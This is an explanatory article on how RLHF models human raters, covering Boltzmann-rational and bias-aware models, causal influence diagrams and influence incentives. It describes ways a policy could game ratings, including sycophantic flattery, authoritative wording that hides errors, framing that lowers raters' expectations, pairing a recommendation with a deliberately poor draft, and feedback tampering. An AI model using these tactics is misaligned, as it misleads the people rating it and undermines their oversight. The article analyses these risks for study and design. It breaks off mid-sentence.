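# Boltzmann-rational and bias-aware models of human raters in reward learning

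## How ratings train AI systems, and where a model of the rater enters

Reward learning is a family of methods for training AI systems on human judgements. Developers ask people to compare or score a system's outputs, and an algorithm infers from those ratings what the people want, so developers do not have to write down a goal in advance. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of fitting language models to human preferences.

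Inferring reward from ratings requires an assumption about how a person's opinion becomes a rating. Most systems assume that raters usually pick the better option and make random errors, which become less frequent as the gap in quality grows. Researchers call such a rater Boltzmann-rational, meaning that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its reward. A bias-aware model also includes factors other than reward, such as wording or tiredness, that shift ratings in a predictable direction. The choice of assumption affects what training rewards and whether an AI system can benefit from influencing its raters.

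A rater is any person whose comparisons, scores or approvals train an AI system. The policy is the rule, usually a language model, that produces the outputs they rate.

### From ratings to behaviour in three steps

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces the method to 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained Atari and robotic agents from pairwise human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues scaled it up to language models in 2022 with InstructGPT. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on demonstrations of good answers, which gives the policy its starting point for the three steps that follow.

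In the first step, a rater reads a prompt and two responses and records which response is better (some projects ask for a score on a single response instead). According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a typical dataset contains the prompt, the responses, the label, often a timestamp and sometimes a rater ID. It usually doesn't record how long the rater had been working or what they had read just before.

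Next, developers fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and an output and returns a single number. The usual method is a Bradley-Terry fit, which takes the probability that a rater prefers A to B to be the logistic function of their reward difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An output whose reward is one point higher has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is three points higher has about a 95% chance. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula assumes that people's choices depend only on the rewards of the two outputs and chance. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three further assumptions in the pipeline: each person has a preference about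 the response, the rating task captures it, and pooling the answers recovers the truth when raters disagree. They accept these assumptions as a fair approximation where one response is clearly better, but doubt them for questions of value.

The last step optimises the policy against the reward model. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, but subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting point:

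average learned reward − (1/η) × KL(policy ‖ starting point)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved. The symbol η stands for optimisation pressure, and the larger it is, the less the penalty restrains the search for reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) explains that developers add the penalty to stop the policy from overoptimising the reward model, which means finding outputs that score well without being good.

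In this last step, the reward model replaces the raters, so whatever influenced their ratings affects the policy only through what the reward model learned. Raters take part again if developers repeat the cycle and ask people to rate the new policy's outputs.

### What can sway a rater

Psychologists have catalogued a great many biases, and four of them bear directly on ratings.

Framing is a change in a judgement caused by wording alone. Ghafouri and colleagues found it in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language.

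Anchoring happens when a rater's judgement shifts towards a value or suggestion they have already seen. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to tag quotes from community conversations about vaccines. When the workers saw no suggestions, the overlap between their majority labels and GPT-4's was 40%. When they saw GPT-4's labels first, it was 81 to 87%, depending on how the interface displayed them. Some of that rise could be workers recognising good suggestions, since the task had no independent right answer.

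Fatigue changes how people rate, often making their answers quicker and more repetitive. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three annotators through successive batches of sentiment labelling. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch to 1.7–1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches, and agreement between them fell most steeply in the late batches. The sample is small, and one annotator showed only a weak trend.

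Agreement bias is a preference for outputs that affirm what someone already believes. For example, if a user writes that a tax cut paid for itself, a rater with this bias prefers a reply that agrees over one that presents contrary evidence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sharma and colleagues, who analyzed existing preference data and found that responses matching a user's views were more likely to be preferred.

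The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that longer answers look more helpful and that fluent wrong answers can be rated above correct ones. Length, order, wording and confidence are matters of presentation that can change an output's rating without changing its true reward.

Rater errors would matter much less if they cancelled out. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, if raters' states vary independently around a stable preference, they act as extra noise that averages out with more labels, but if they persistently push judgements in one direction, more labels do not remove the bias. They propose that stressful working conditions shift preferences in this way, a hypothesis they have yet to test. Ghafouri and colleagues did find a directional difference in PluriHarms, where the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on average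 than the more consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

If presentation moves ratings, a policy may be able to score better by changing the rater's judgement and not by producing a better output. That situation is an influence incentive. One way of looking for it before training anything is to draw a causal influence diagram, a graph with three kinds of node: decisions, chance variables, and utilities that the decision-maker tries to maximise. Arrows stand for causal influence, except that an arrow into a decision marks what the decision-maker knows at the time. The simplest diagram for ratings is a chain:

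output → rater's judgement → rating → utility

The output is the decision, the judgement and the rating are chance variables, and the utility is the rating turned into a number.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive on such diagrams. There is such an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy, expected utility would change if X took the value it would have had under some other decision d while the decision's other effects stayed the same. In the paper's notation, the expectation of U with X set to X_d differs from the expectation of U, given what the agent observes when it decides. The paper also proves a criterion that needs no calculation. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility, as one does through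 the rater's judgement.

Their own example is a recommender system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the diagram admits an incentive to shift opinions. They propose removing this path by rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, warn that removing one variable from the path achieves little if another variable that moves with it remains. *MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to compare training methods. It shows that an ordinary reinforcement learner has a control incentive over every later state and reward, while an agent trained by its more short-sighted method has one only over the current state and the current rewards, which still include the overseer's approval.

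*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the graph, which gives only the structure, from its parameterisation, the numbers that fix how each variable responds to the others. In the theorem, a graph with the relevant path "admits" an incentive in the sense that some parameterisation would produce it. Carey and colleagues prove this half of the theorem by constructing a case in which every variable along the path copies the one before it. Real raters may behave nothing like that. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) therefore cautions that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can never establish that one is present.

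Suppose an answer has a true reward of 1, and the policy chooses only between plain and confident wording.

| Rater | Rating if plain | Rating if confident | Best wording for the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores wording | 1 | 1 | Either |
| Likes confidence | 1 | 1.5 | Confident |
| Distrusts confidence | 1 | 0.5 | Plain |

All three raters fit the same diagram, and only the numbers in the rater model distinguish them. The rater who ignores wording creates no incentive to control the judgement. The other two create incentives of equal size in opposite directions.

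The toy case also holds the true reward fixed, because a better answer raises its rating through the rater's judgement too. A control incentive on the judgement is therefore not enough to establish an influence incentive. Whether there is an influence incentive depends on what the policy could gain through the judgement with the quality of the output held constant.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives and requires prior knowledge of the causal structure. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) likewise calls the analysis descriptive because it starts from a given graph.

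The reward-tampering paper extends the approach to systems that can affect their own reward function. It uses the term "feedback tampering" for an agent's influence on how people train or update that function. In its main example, an agent in a grid world starts with a reward function that wrongly rewards collecting rocks. Visiting the user's square would correct the function to reward only diamonds, while other squares switch the rewards directly. The optimal ordinary learner makes both rewards positive and collects everything.

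Swaying a rater with confident wording is much milder, and whether it counts as tampering depends on what the designer assumed. The paper defines tampering as breaking the conditions under which the user expects the implemented reward function to match the intended one. If those conditions include raters not being swayed by wording, then swaying them that way is tampering. However, the paper models agents that learn while they act, and says only that many of its results should carry over to training in separate phases. In a single round of RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy trains, so the policy cannot tamper with the feedback until the next round of ratings.

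### Four places where a rater model can sit

The term "rater model" can refer to four different things, and an error in each causes different problems. The rater in the toy case, who gives confident wording an extra half point, can serve as an example.

If an analyst's diagram leaves out the arrow from wording to judgement, training is unaffected, but people relying on the diagram can approve a design as free of influence incentives when it has one. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues point out that a diagram may only approximate reality. Their example is Super Mario, where the right sequence of moves makes the game run arbitrary code, a possibility few people would have included in a diagram of the game. An analyst can also draw the arrow correctly but misestimate the effect, and then guard against overconfidence in a system whose raters actually reward hedging.

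A reward-learning algorithm contains a model of the rater, even if nobody thinks of it as one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that developers typically fix a single rationality coefficient, β, for all raters and comparisons, which treats every departure from reward as uniform random noise. If raters give confidently worded answers an extra half point, such an algorithm attributes the half point to reward. The reward model then scores confident wording more highly, and the policy learns to produce it.

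Standard checks may not reveal that anything is wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on preference data after swapping some of the labels at random. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. With half of them swapped, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers did no better than picking at random, yet the scores it gave to its picks kept rising as the pool grew. The experiment shows that the accuracy check is insensitive to random label errors, but it did not test the effect of consistent bias. Such bias could well be harder to detect, because test labels from the same raters would share it.

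An AI system may also have its own model of people. The reward-tampering paper describes agents that treat human feedback as evidence about an intended reward function which they never observe. These agents need a rule for how people produce feedback, and a designer has to supply it because the agents cannot learn it from data. The Boltzmann-rational rule is a common proposal, but feedback that the agent has tampered with may not follow it. If the rule is wrong, the agent may dismiss a sound correction as uninformative and continue as before. An accurate model can also be unsafe, because a system that correctly represents the half point for confident wording could use that knowledge to raise its ratings. A policy can exploit a bias even without such a model, since trial and error during training can lead it to the confident wording.

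The other three are supposed to describe the real rater. Here the fault is the bias itself, which enters the data before any algorithm runs. Asking raters what moved them may not reveal the bias, because they can also be wrong about their own judgements. Wu had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the response the person had rejected and labelled it as the one they had chosen. People failed to notice 91% of the time, and some praised details found only in the response they had rejected.

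## The Boltzmann-rational rater and what it leaves out

A Boltzmann-rational rater ignores wording, like one of the raters in the toy case above, but makes random mistakes. The model gives a probability for every option the rater could choose. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

P(choose c) = exp(β × r(c)) / sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over all options c′

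Here r(c) is the option's reward and β is the rationality coefficient. Each option gets a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and its probability is its share of the total weight. With only two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula with β included:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. With β = 1 the weights are about 7.39 and 2.72, so the rater chooses A 73% of the time. Other values of β give other success rates for the same pair:

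| β | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 10 | over 99.9% |

The formula depends only on β times the reward gap, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. This makes the scale of β arbitrary, and the Bradley-Terry fit sets it to 1.

Jeon and colleagues also use the formula to infer rewards from choices. Suppose a developer thinks A is as likely to be one point better than B as one point worse. With β = 1, one choice of A raises the probability that A is better to 73%, and a second, independent choice of A raises it to 88%. Jeon and colleagues apply the same reasoning to behaviour that nobody intended as a rating. For example, a person who switches a robot off has in effect chosen a stationary robot over whatever the robot was about to do.

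### From chess ratings to reward learning

Zermelo published the two-option model in 1928 in work on chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*). Luce extended it to longer lists in 1959 with his choice axiom, under which removing an option doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities of choosing the others. If people choose A, B and C 50%, 25% and 25% of the time, they must choose A over B two times in three when C is absent. It follows that each option has a fixed positive weight, and that the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the available options. Making the weight an exponential function of reward gives the Boltzmann formula.

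The economist Daniel McFadden turned these ideas into a practical model, which economists call a logit, for forecasting choices such as whether to travel by car or bus. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the preference model in RLHF is a binary logit, so developers who fit a reward model are estimating the kind of choice model economists have used for decades, with an AI system's outputs as the alternatives.

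### Two ways to derive the formula

Jeon and colleagues start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. They describe a satisficer as someone whose average reward falls short of the best available by a fixed amount, ε. Many patterns of choice fit that description. To avoid adding further assumptions, they select the pattern with maximum entropy, which spreads choices as evenly as the shortfall allows. The result is the Boltzmann formula, and a larger ε corresponds to a smaller β.

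For example, if three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a Boltzmann rater with β = 1 chooses them about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time, for an average reward of 1.58. A rater who chose the best option 79% of the time, the worst 21% and the middle one never would have the same average, but an analyst would need a reason to believe that anyone chooses that way.

The maximum-entropy argument is weaker for the pairwise comparisons common in RLHF. With two options, the average shortfall ε already determines the choice probabilities, so maximising entropy adds nothing. Holding β constant also makes ε vary from pair to pair. At β = 1, ε is 0.27 points when the two rewards differ by one point and 0.14 when they differ by three. The argument gives no reason to hold β constant across pairs rather than ε.

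The other derivation assumes that people always choose whatever seems best to them at that moment. The model adds random noise to each option's reward, and the rater picks the option with the highest total. If the noise terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, the choices follow the Boltzmann formula. With two options, the rater picks A unless B's noise exceeds A's by more than A's reward exceeds B's. The difference between two Gumbel draws follows a logistic distribution, which gives the two-option formula. Less spread in the noise means a higher β.

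McFadden (1976) reports in *Quantal Choice Analysis* that no other independent, identically distributed noise produces exactly this formula. Normally distributed noise gives a model Thurstone proposed in 1927, but Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually give very similar fits, so the exact shape of the curve matters little.

The source of the noise matters more. McFadden observes that one person whose tastes vary at random from choice to choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with fixed but different tastes. If 27% of ratings favour the option with less reward, the formula is the same whether those ratings are mistakes or the sound judgements of a minority. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* therefore warns that pooling ratings from people who differ does not recover a neutral human preference, because the resulting score depends on how developers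 sampled and combined the ratings.

### What the formula assumes about raters

Under the formula, only reward affects a choice. Each output has a single reward value, so how often raters prefer A to B and B to C determines how often they prefer A to C. If both of the first two rates are 73%, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A to C 88% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that human preferences can instead form a cycle when different attributes dominate different comparisons. For instance, a rater might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its tone.

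The Boltzmann model also leaves out systematic errors. The chance of choosing the worse output depends on the size of the reward gap, regardless of which output is longer, more confident or first on the screen. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) offers an alternative model because people's departures from optimal behaviour are often systematic. It warns that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, it will not recover the right reward when the reward is unknown.

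The model also assumes that the rater's state doesn't change, so the same rewards and the same β apply to the first comparison of the day and the five-hundredth. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) objects that people's energy and motivation vary, and that people learn about a system as they use it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) has to add learning to the model separately, by assuming that a person's estimate of the reward approaches the truth over time.

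A person's preferences may also change, and an AI system may cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models this by letting the same event have one reward under a person's earlier preferences and another under their later ones. Someone must then decide which preferences count before one output can be called better than another. The paper compares eight ways of deciding and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

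### Near-duplicates and irrelevant alternatives

The remaining assumption is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which requires the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two options to stay the same whatever other options are available. The Boltzmann formula guarantees this because dividing A's probability by B's cancels their shared denominator and leaves exp(β(r(A) − r(B))), which doesn't involve any other option.

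The Boltzmann-rational model gives odd results when some options are nearly the same. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023) describe a system that guesses someone's favourite pet. If "dog" and "cat" have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. When "feline" joins the list with the same reward, each option's chance becomes one in three, so "dog" becomes less likely just because cats now have two names. A sensible model would leave "dog" at 50% and split the other half between "cat" and "feline".

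*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) tested how people respond to near-duplicate options by asking participants to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A separate group of 37 people saw two more routes on the right, much like the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of them would go left, but 41% did. The paper's own model, which gives an option less weight when similar options surround it, predicted 47.5%. The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the paper's, although a group this small could not rule out a modest effect of the duplicates.

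Near-duplicates are hard to avoid in language, since almost any answer has many paraphrases. Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw is mild in the usual set-up, where a rater sees two responses. It became serious when they trained a reward model on queries containing one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Even when a large majority preferred GPT-4's responses, the reward model scored GPT-3.5's higher. To see how this can happen, suppose 70% of raters prefer GPT-4's style and pick one of its three responses at random. Each of those responses wins about 23% of the time, while the GPT-3.5 response wins 30%, so a reward model fitted under IIA gives the GPT-3.5 response a higher reward.

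Pairwise data do not entirely remove the problem. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) shows that under the standard algorithm, adding near-copies of existing responses to the dataset can shift the learned rewards. If raters disagree, there may be no set of scores that matches every comparison. The fitted scores are then a compromise, and extra copies change which comparisons influence them most. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that the number of variants can then alter how often the trained policy produces answers from that group. A weighted version of the fit avoids this, provided that similar responses have similar chances of winning.

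### Why presentation cannot raise approval

Because only reward matters, a policy facing a Boltzmann rater gains nothing from presentation. The argument takes four steps:

1. The policy changes the wording, order, length or confidence of output A without making it better or worse.
2. A's true reward stays the same, because that is what it means for the change to be one of presentation. (Wording that helps a reader understand an answer makes the answer better, so it does not count.)
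3. The alternative's reward and β stay the same too, so β(r(A) − r(B)) does not move.
4. The probability of approval depends on nothing else, so it does not move either.

If response A has a reward of 2 and response B has a reward of 1, the Boltzmann-rational model predicts that the rater will choose A 73% of the time at β = 1, whether A's wording is plain or confident. Changing β to represent a more or less careless rater changes this percentage, but the wording still has no effect on it.

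The policy can still raise approval by improving its output. Increasing A's reward from 2 to 3 raises its chance of winning to 88%. Reducing B's reward from 1 to 0 has exactly the same effect, because the formula contains only the gap. A policy could use this second lever if it supplied both options and training rewarded it whenever a particular one won. For example, an assistant that earned reward when users accepted its recommended draft could place a deliberately poor draft beside it. In standard RLHF the policy often writes both responses in a comparison, but training then rewards it for the reward model's score on one output at a time, so it has no opponent to weaken. (A policy that could make raters more or less careful would have a further lever, but the standard model holds β fixed.)

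The policy still has a control incentive on the rater's judgement, because better answers raise approval through that judgement. But it cannot raise approval when answer quality is held constant, so it has no influence incentive.

### Removing an incentive and hiding it

If real raters favour confident answers, confident wording keeps its advantage even when designers model the raters as Boltzmann-rational. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) distinguishes between removing an incentive and hiding it. Designers can remove an incentive to influence people by restricting the system to actions that cannot affect them, or potentially by penalising influence so heavily that it brings no net gain. They can hide the incentive by designing the system to ignore it, for instance by optimising with an inaccurate causal model in which outputs have no effect on part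 of a person's state. Influence would still improve the system's results, but the system chooses its actions as if it would not.

Suppose again that confident wording adds half a point to an answer's apparent reward. A plainly worded answer with a reward of 2 beats an alternative with a reward of 1 in 73% of comparisons. Confident wording raises that to 82%.

The diagram plays no part in training, so drawing the rater as Boltzmann-rational neither removes nor hides this incentive. If the reward-learning algorithm itself assumes a Boltzmann-rational rater, the learned reward includes the extra half point, so the assumption doesn't hide the incentive there either.

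By contrast, a system that plans with a Boltzmann model of its raters predicts that each version of its answer would win 73% of the time. It therefore has no reason to choose the confident version, even though that version would actually win 82% of the time. If the system updates its model using the ratings it receives, the nine-point difference may start to appear in its predictions. Developers could also restore the incentive to sound confident without changing the model, by running several versions of the system and keeping whichever wins the most approval.

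Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this kind of reversal in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. They built a task with two quantities to predict. Both averaged zero, so zero was the right prediction for each, but predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other easier to predict at the next step. An ordinary learner, which adjusts only to its current error, behaved as intended. They then added an outer loop that trained several learners in parallel and repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. This could lead to high rates of failure, with learners giving up accuracy on one quantity to make the other more predictable, even though performance was measured the same way. In a simulated news recommender, the outer loop also produced earlier, faster and larger changes in users' interests. Moving learners between environments solved the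 problem in the simple tasks but did not work well in the recommender.

Designers can hide an incentive deliberately. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), designers specify a "delicate state", such as a person's beliefs, and train the agent only on effects that do not pass through it. The paper describes this as removing the agent's control incentive, whereas Carroll and colleagues cite it as a way of hiding one. Both descriptions fit because the training objective no longer rewards influencing the delicate state, but the environment still would.

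To remove the incentive for confident wording, developers would have to change what raters see or how they respond to it. For example, developers could rewrite every answer in the same neutral style before showing it to raters. Raters would then choose plain and confident drafts equally often, as they do in the model.

### Why researchers keep using the model

Lindner and El-Assady criticize the Boltzmann rater but acknowledge that simple models of people keep learning tractable and that more realistic ones will probably make reinforcement learning harder. McFadden faced the same trade-off in 1976. He described a model that handles near-duplicates properly by letting tastes for shared features vary across people. Unlike the logit, which needs only exponentials and a sum, this model had no convenient formula for its probabilities with more than two options, and the calculations became impractical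 beyond four.

The model also allows for rater errors. If a developer assumed that raters never made mistakes, every choice would strictly constrain the reward function, and only equal rewards for A and B could explain seven choices of A and three of B. A Boltzmann fit with β = 1 puts A ahead by 0.85 points and treats the three choices of B as noise. With a smaller β, each rating counts for less. At β = 0.1, a single choice of A raises the developer's confidence in the earlier example from 50% to only 52.5%. Allowing for errors in this way helps only with random mistakes, because a consistent bias does not average out.

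Finally, the model's user does not have to decide which biases raters have, how strong they are, or whether the noise consists of mistakes or differences in taste. McFadden's best-known forecast suggests that such a simple model can do well. Before San Francisco's BART railway opened, his team predicted that it would carry 6.3% of work trips, while the official forecast was about 15%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden admits in Access Magazine that the forecast was partly right for the wrong reasons, since it overestimated both bus use and people's willingness to walk to public transport. He accepts that perceptions sway choices, but argues that people learn rules, such as adding up the distances on a map instead of trusting their eyes, that stop them from straying far from their own interests.

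Raters may have less chance to learn such rules because they often never find out that a judgement was wrong. McFadden's commuters also chose among options that did not adapt to exploit their errors, whereas a policy in training tries many outputs and shifts towards those that score well. A bias that hardly matters across ordinary answers can therefore matter a great deal in the answers that training favours.

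## Models that include framing, anchoring, agreement and fatigue

The Boltzmann formula contains only two quantities that presentation could affect: the reward gap between the options and the rationality coefficient β. A bias-aware rater model lets presentation change one of them. Agreement, confidence, framing and anchoring change how large the gap looks to the rater, while fatigue changes β. (Raters can also misjudge an answer because they believe something false, which creates an incentive of its own.)

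Experiments in which people rated text support some of these models much better than others.

### Agreement and confidence as a bonus

The simplest bias-aware model adds a presentation bonus, b, to an output's reward. The rater then compares the totals:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−β[(r(A) + b(A)) − (r(B) + b(B))])

The half point that raters gave for confident wording in the earlier examples was a bonus of this kind, and they can also give one for agreement with the user. The way the policy writes therefore changes b.

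Suppose a user asks whether a short story is ready to send to a magazine. An honest answer, with a reward of 2, explains that the ending doesn't work. A flattering answer, with a reward of 1, praises the story and recommends sending it. With β = 1 and no bonus for agreeing with the user, the rater chooses the flattering answer 27% of the time. If agreement earns a bonus of 1.5, the flattering answer's total rises to 2.5 and the rater chooses it 62% of the time.

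The flattering answer wins more than half of the comparisons only if its bonus exceeds the reward gap, which is 1 here. A bonus of 0.5 would raise its chance of winning to 38%, but a policy choosing between the two would still do better with the honest answer.

Flattery lowers the reward in this example because the praise replaces the criticism. A policy that can keep the criticism and also praise the story's good parts gets the full reward of 2 plus the bonus. An influence incentive therefore exists whenever b differs from zero, but it favours a worse answer only when the bonus exceeds the reward lost in earning it.

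In this formula β multiplies the bonus as well as the reward, so a more consistent rater is also more consistently fooled. At β = 3 the flattering answer wins 82% of the time. An analyst could instead add a fixed push, c, outside the multiplication:

P(flattering preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − β × reward gap))

With c = 1.5, the result is again 62% at β = 1, but it drops to 18% at β = 3 because a more careful rater now gives more weight to quality but not to flattery. In this version, flattery wins more than half the time when c > β × reward gap. The idea of a bonus does not determine which version is right.

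In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) estimated effects of this kind from existing preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression to predict the raters' choices from those features. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

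Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which response won, though not always the best, and truthfulness also predicted winning. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Moving from 50% to 56% requires a bonus of about 0.24 at β = 1, which in the short-story example would raise the flattering answer's chance from 27% to only 32%. A bonus of that size changes which answer is more likely to win only when the two are nearly equal in quality.

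An average over thousands of ordinary conversations could hide larger effects in particular cases, so Sharma and colleagues also tested raters directly. They assembled 266 misconceptions and, for each one, paired a correction that explained the mistake with a persuasive answer that agreed with the user. To make each agreeing answer convincing, they generated 4,096 candidates and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions (those to which the language model Claude 2 gave a higher probability of being true). The workers were judging replies to somebody else's mistake, so the experiment tested their ability to see through persuasive writing more than any wish to hear their own views confirmed.

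Open flattery seems to have less effect on people. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) generated 100 opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is "just lazy compared to classical techniques". They produced two versions of each answer that differed mainly in how much they agreed with the user. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the more flattering version only about half the time. Language models acting as judges chose it about 75–85% of the time.

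With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so this result is compatible with the 6-point effect in the hh-rlhf data. It is hard to reconcile with a bonus of 1.5, which would make the flattering version win 82% of comparisons between answers of equal quality.

The bonus b probably also varies from prompt to prompt. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined three preference datasets, including hh-rlhf, with a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the difference varied in size between datasets. The largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. When the user is right, agreeing improves the answer, so its effect belongs in r rather than b.

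Confident wording has a clearer effect, at least on how well people spot mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave five language models hidden instructions that made them sound more or less assertive, or more or less complex, and collected 7,200 annotations of 1,500 outputs. The tasks were summarising news, describing products and answering how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers, told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked errors in the outputs, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves.

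| Instruction to the language model | Outputs crowdworkers marked as containing factual errors | Outputs researchers marked as containing factual errors |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Hosking and colleagues found errors in authoritative outputs about twice as often as in cautious ones, yet crowdworkers reported errors in the authoritative outputs less than a third as often. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not strictly unbiased. The cautious outputs also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may explain part of the difference in true errors. A separate group of workers gave higher overall quality scores to more assertive outputs (correlation 0.68), although good answers may simply sound more assertive.

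A constant bonus describes this pattern poorly. Dividing the crowdworkers' error rate by the researchers' suggests that the workers noticed roughly 57% of errors in cautious outputs and 9% in authoritative ones. If a noticed error lowers an answer's score by 3 points, authoritative wording raises a wrong answer's score by about 1.4 points on average and leaves a correct answer's score unchanged, so the incentive to sound confident is greatest when the answer is wrong.

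Reward learning may also encourage policies to guess when they are uncertain of the facts. In an earlier part of the same study, refusals lowered overall scores much more than factual errors did, and the instruction to sound cautious raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

### Framing as a movable reference point

A bonus makes an answer look better by a fixed amount. Framing can work differently, by changing what the rater compares the answer with. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people evaluate outcomes, measures value from a reference point, R:

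v(r) = (r − R)^α if r is at least R

v(r) = −λ(R − r)^α if r is below R

The number λ is greater than 1, so a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. The exponent α is usually a little below 1, so each additional point matters less the further the outcome is from R. In the best-known illustration, which Ghafouri and colleagues mention, people choose differently when a 90% survival rate is described as a 10% mortality rate. The first wording encourages people to compare the outcome with nobody surviving, and the second with everybody surviving, so they see the same outcome as either a large gain or a small but heavily weighted loss.

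To model ratings this way, an analyst replaces r with v(r) in the Boltzmann formula. The policy can then shift R by producing text that changes what the rater expects. If λ = 2, α = 1 and the rater expects an answer worth 1.5, an honest answer worth 2 counts as a gain of 0.5. A flattering answer worth 1 falls short by 0.5, which counts as −1, so the rater prefers it to the honest answer 18% of the time.

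If the flattering answer opens with a note that it is a quick first impression, the rater's expectation of it drops to 0. The rater then sees it as a gain of 1 and chooses it 62% of the time, even though it gives the story's author the same bad advice as before.

This works only if the rater holds the two answers to different standards. If expectations fall to 0 for both, their values are 2 and 1, and the flattering answer wins 27% of the time. With a shared reference point, the better answer always has the higher value, so moving that point can change the size of the gap but not its direction. A policy with the better answer would gain by raising shared expectations. At R = 3, both answers count as losses, loss aversion doubles the gap, and the honest answer's chance of winning rises from 73% to 88%. When raters score one response at a time, there is no competing response, so lowering expectations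 always helps the policy.

No study appears to have fitted a movable reference point to people's ratings of AI answers. The closest experiments vary the wording of a text and measure whether people's judgements change. For example, in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026) used a language model to reword factual claims in five styles without adding new facts. In the consensus style, a claim that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas began with "It is widely acknowledged that". The other styles appealed to authority, prestige, emotion or sensation.

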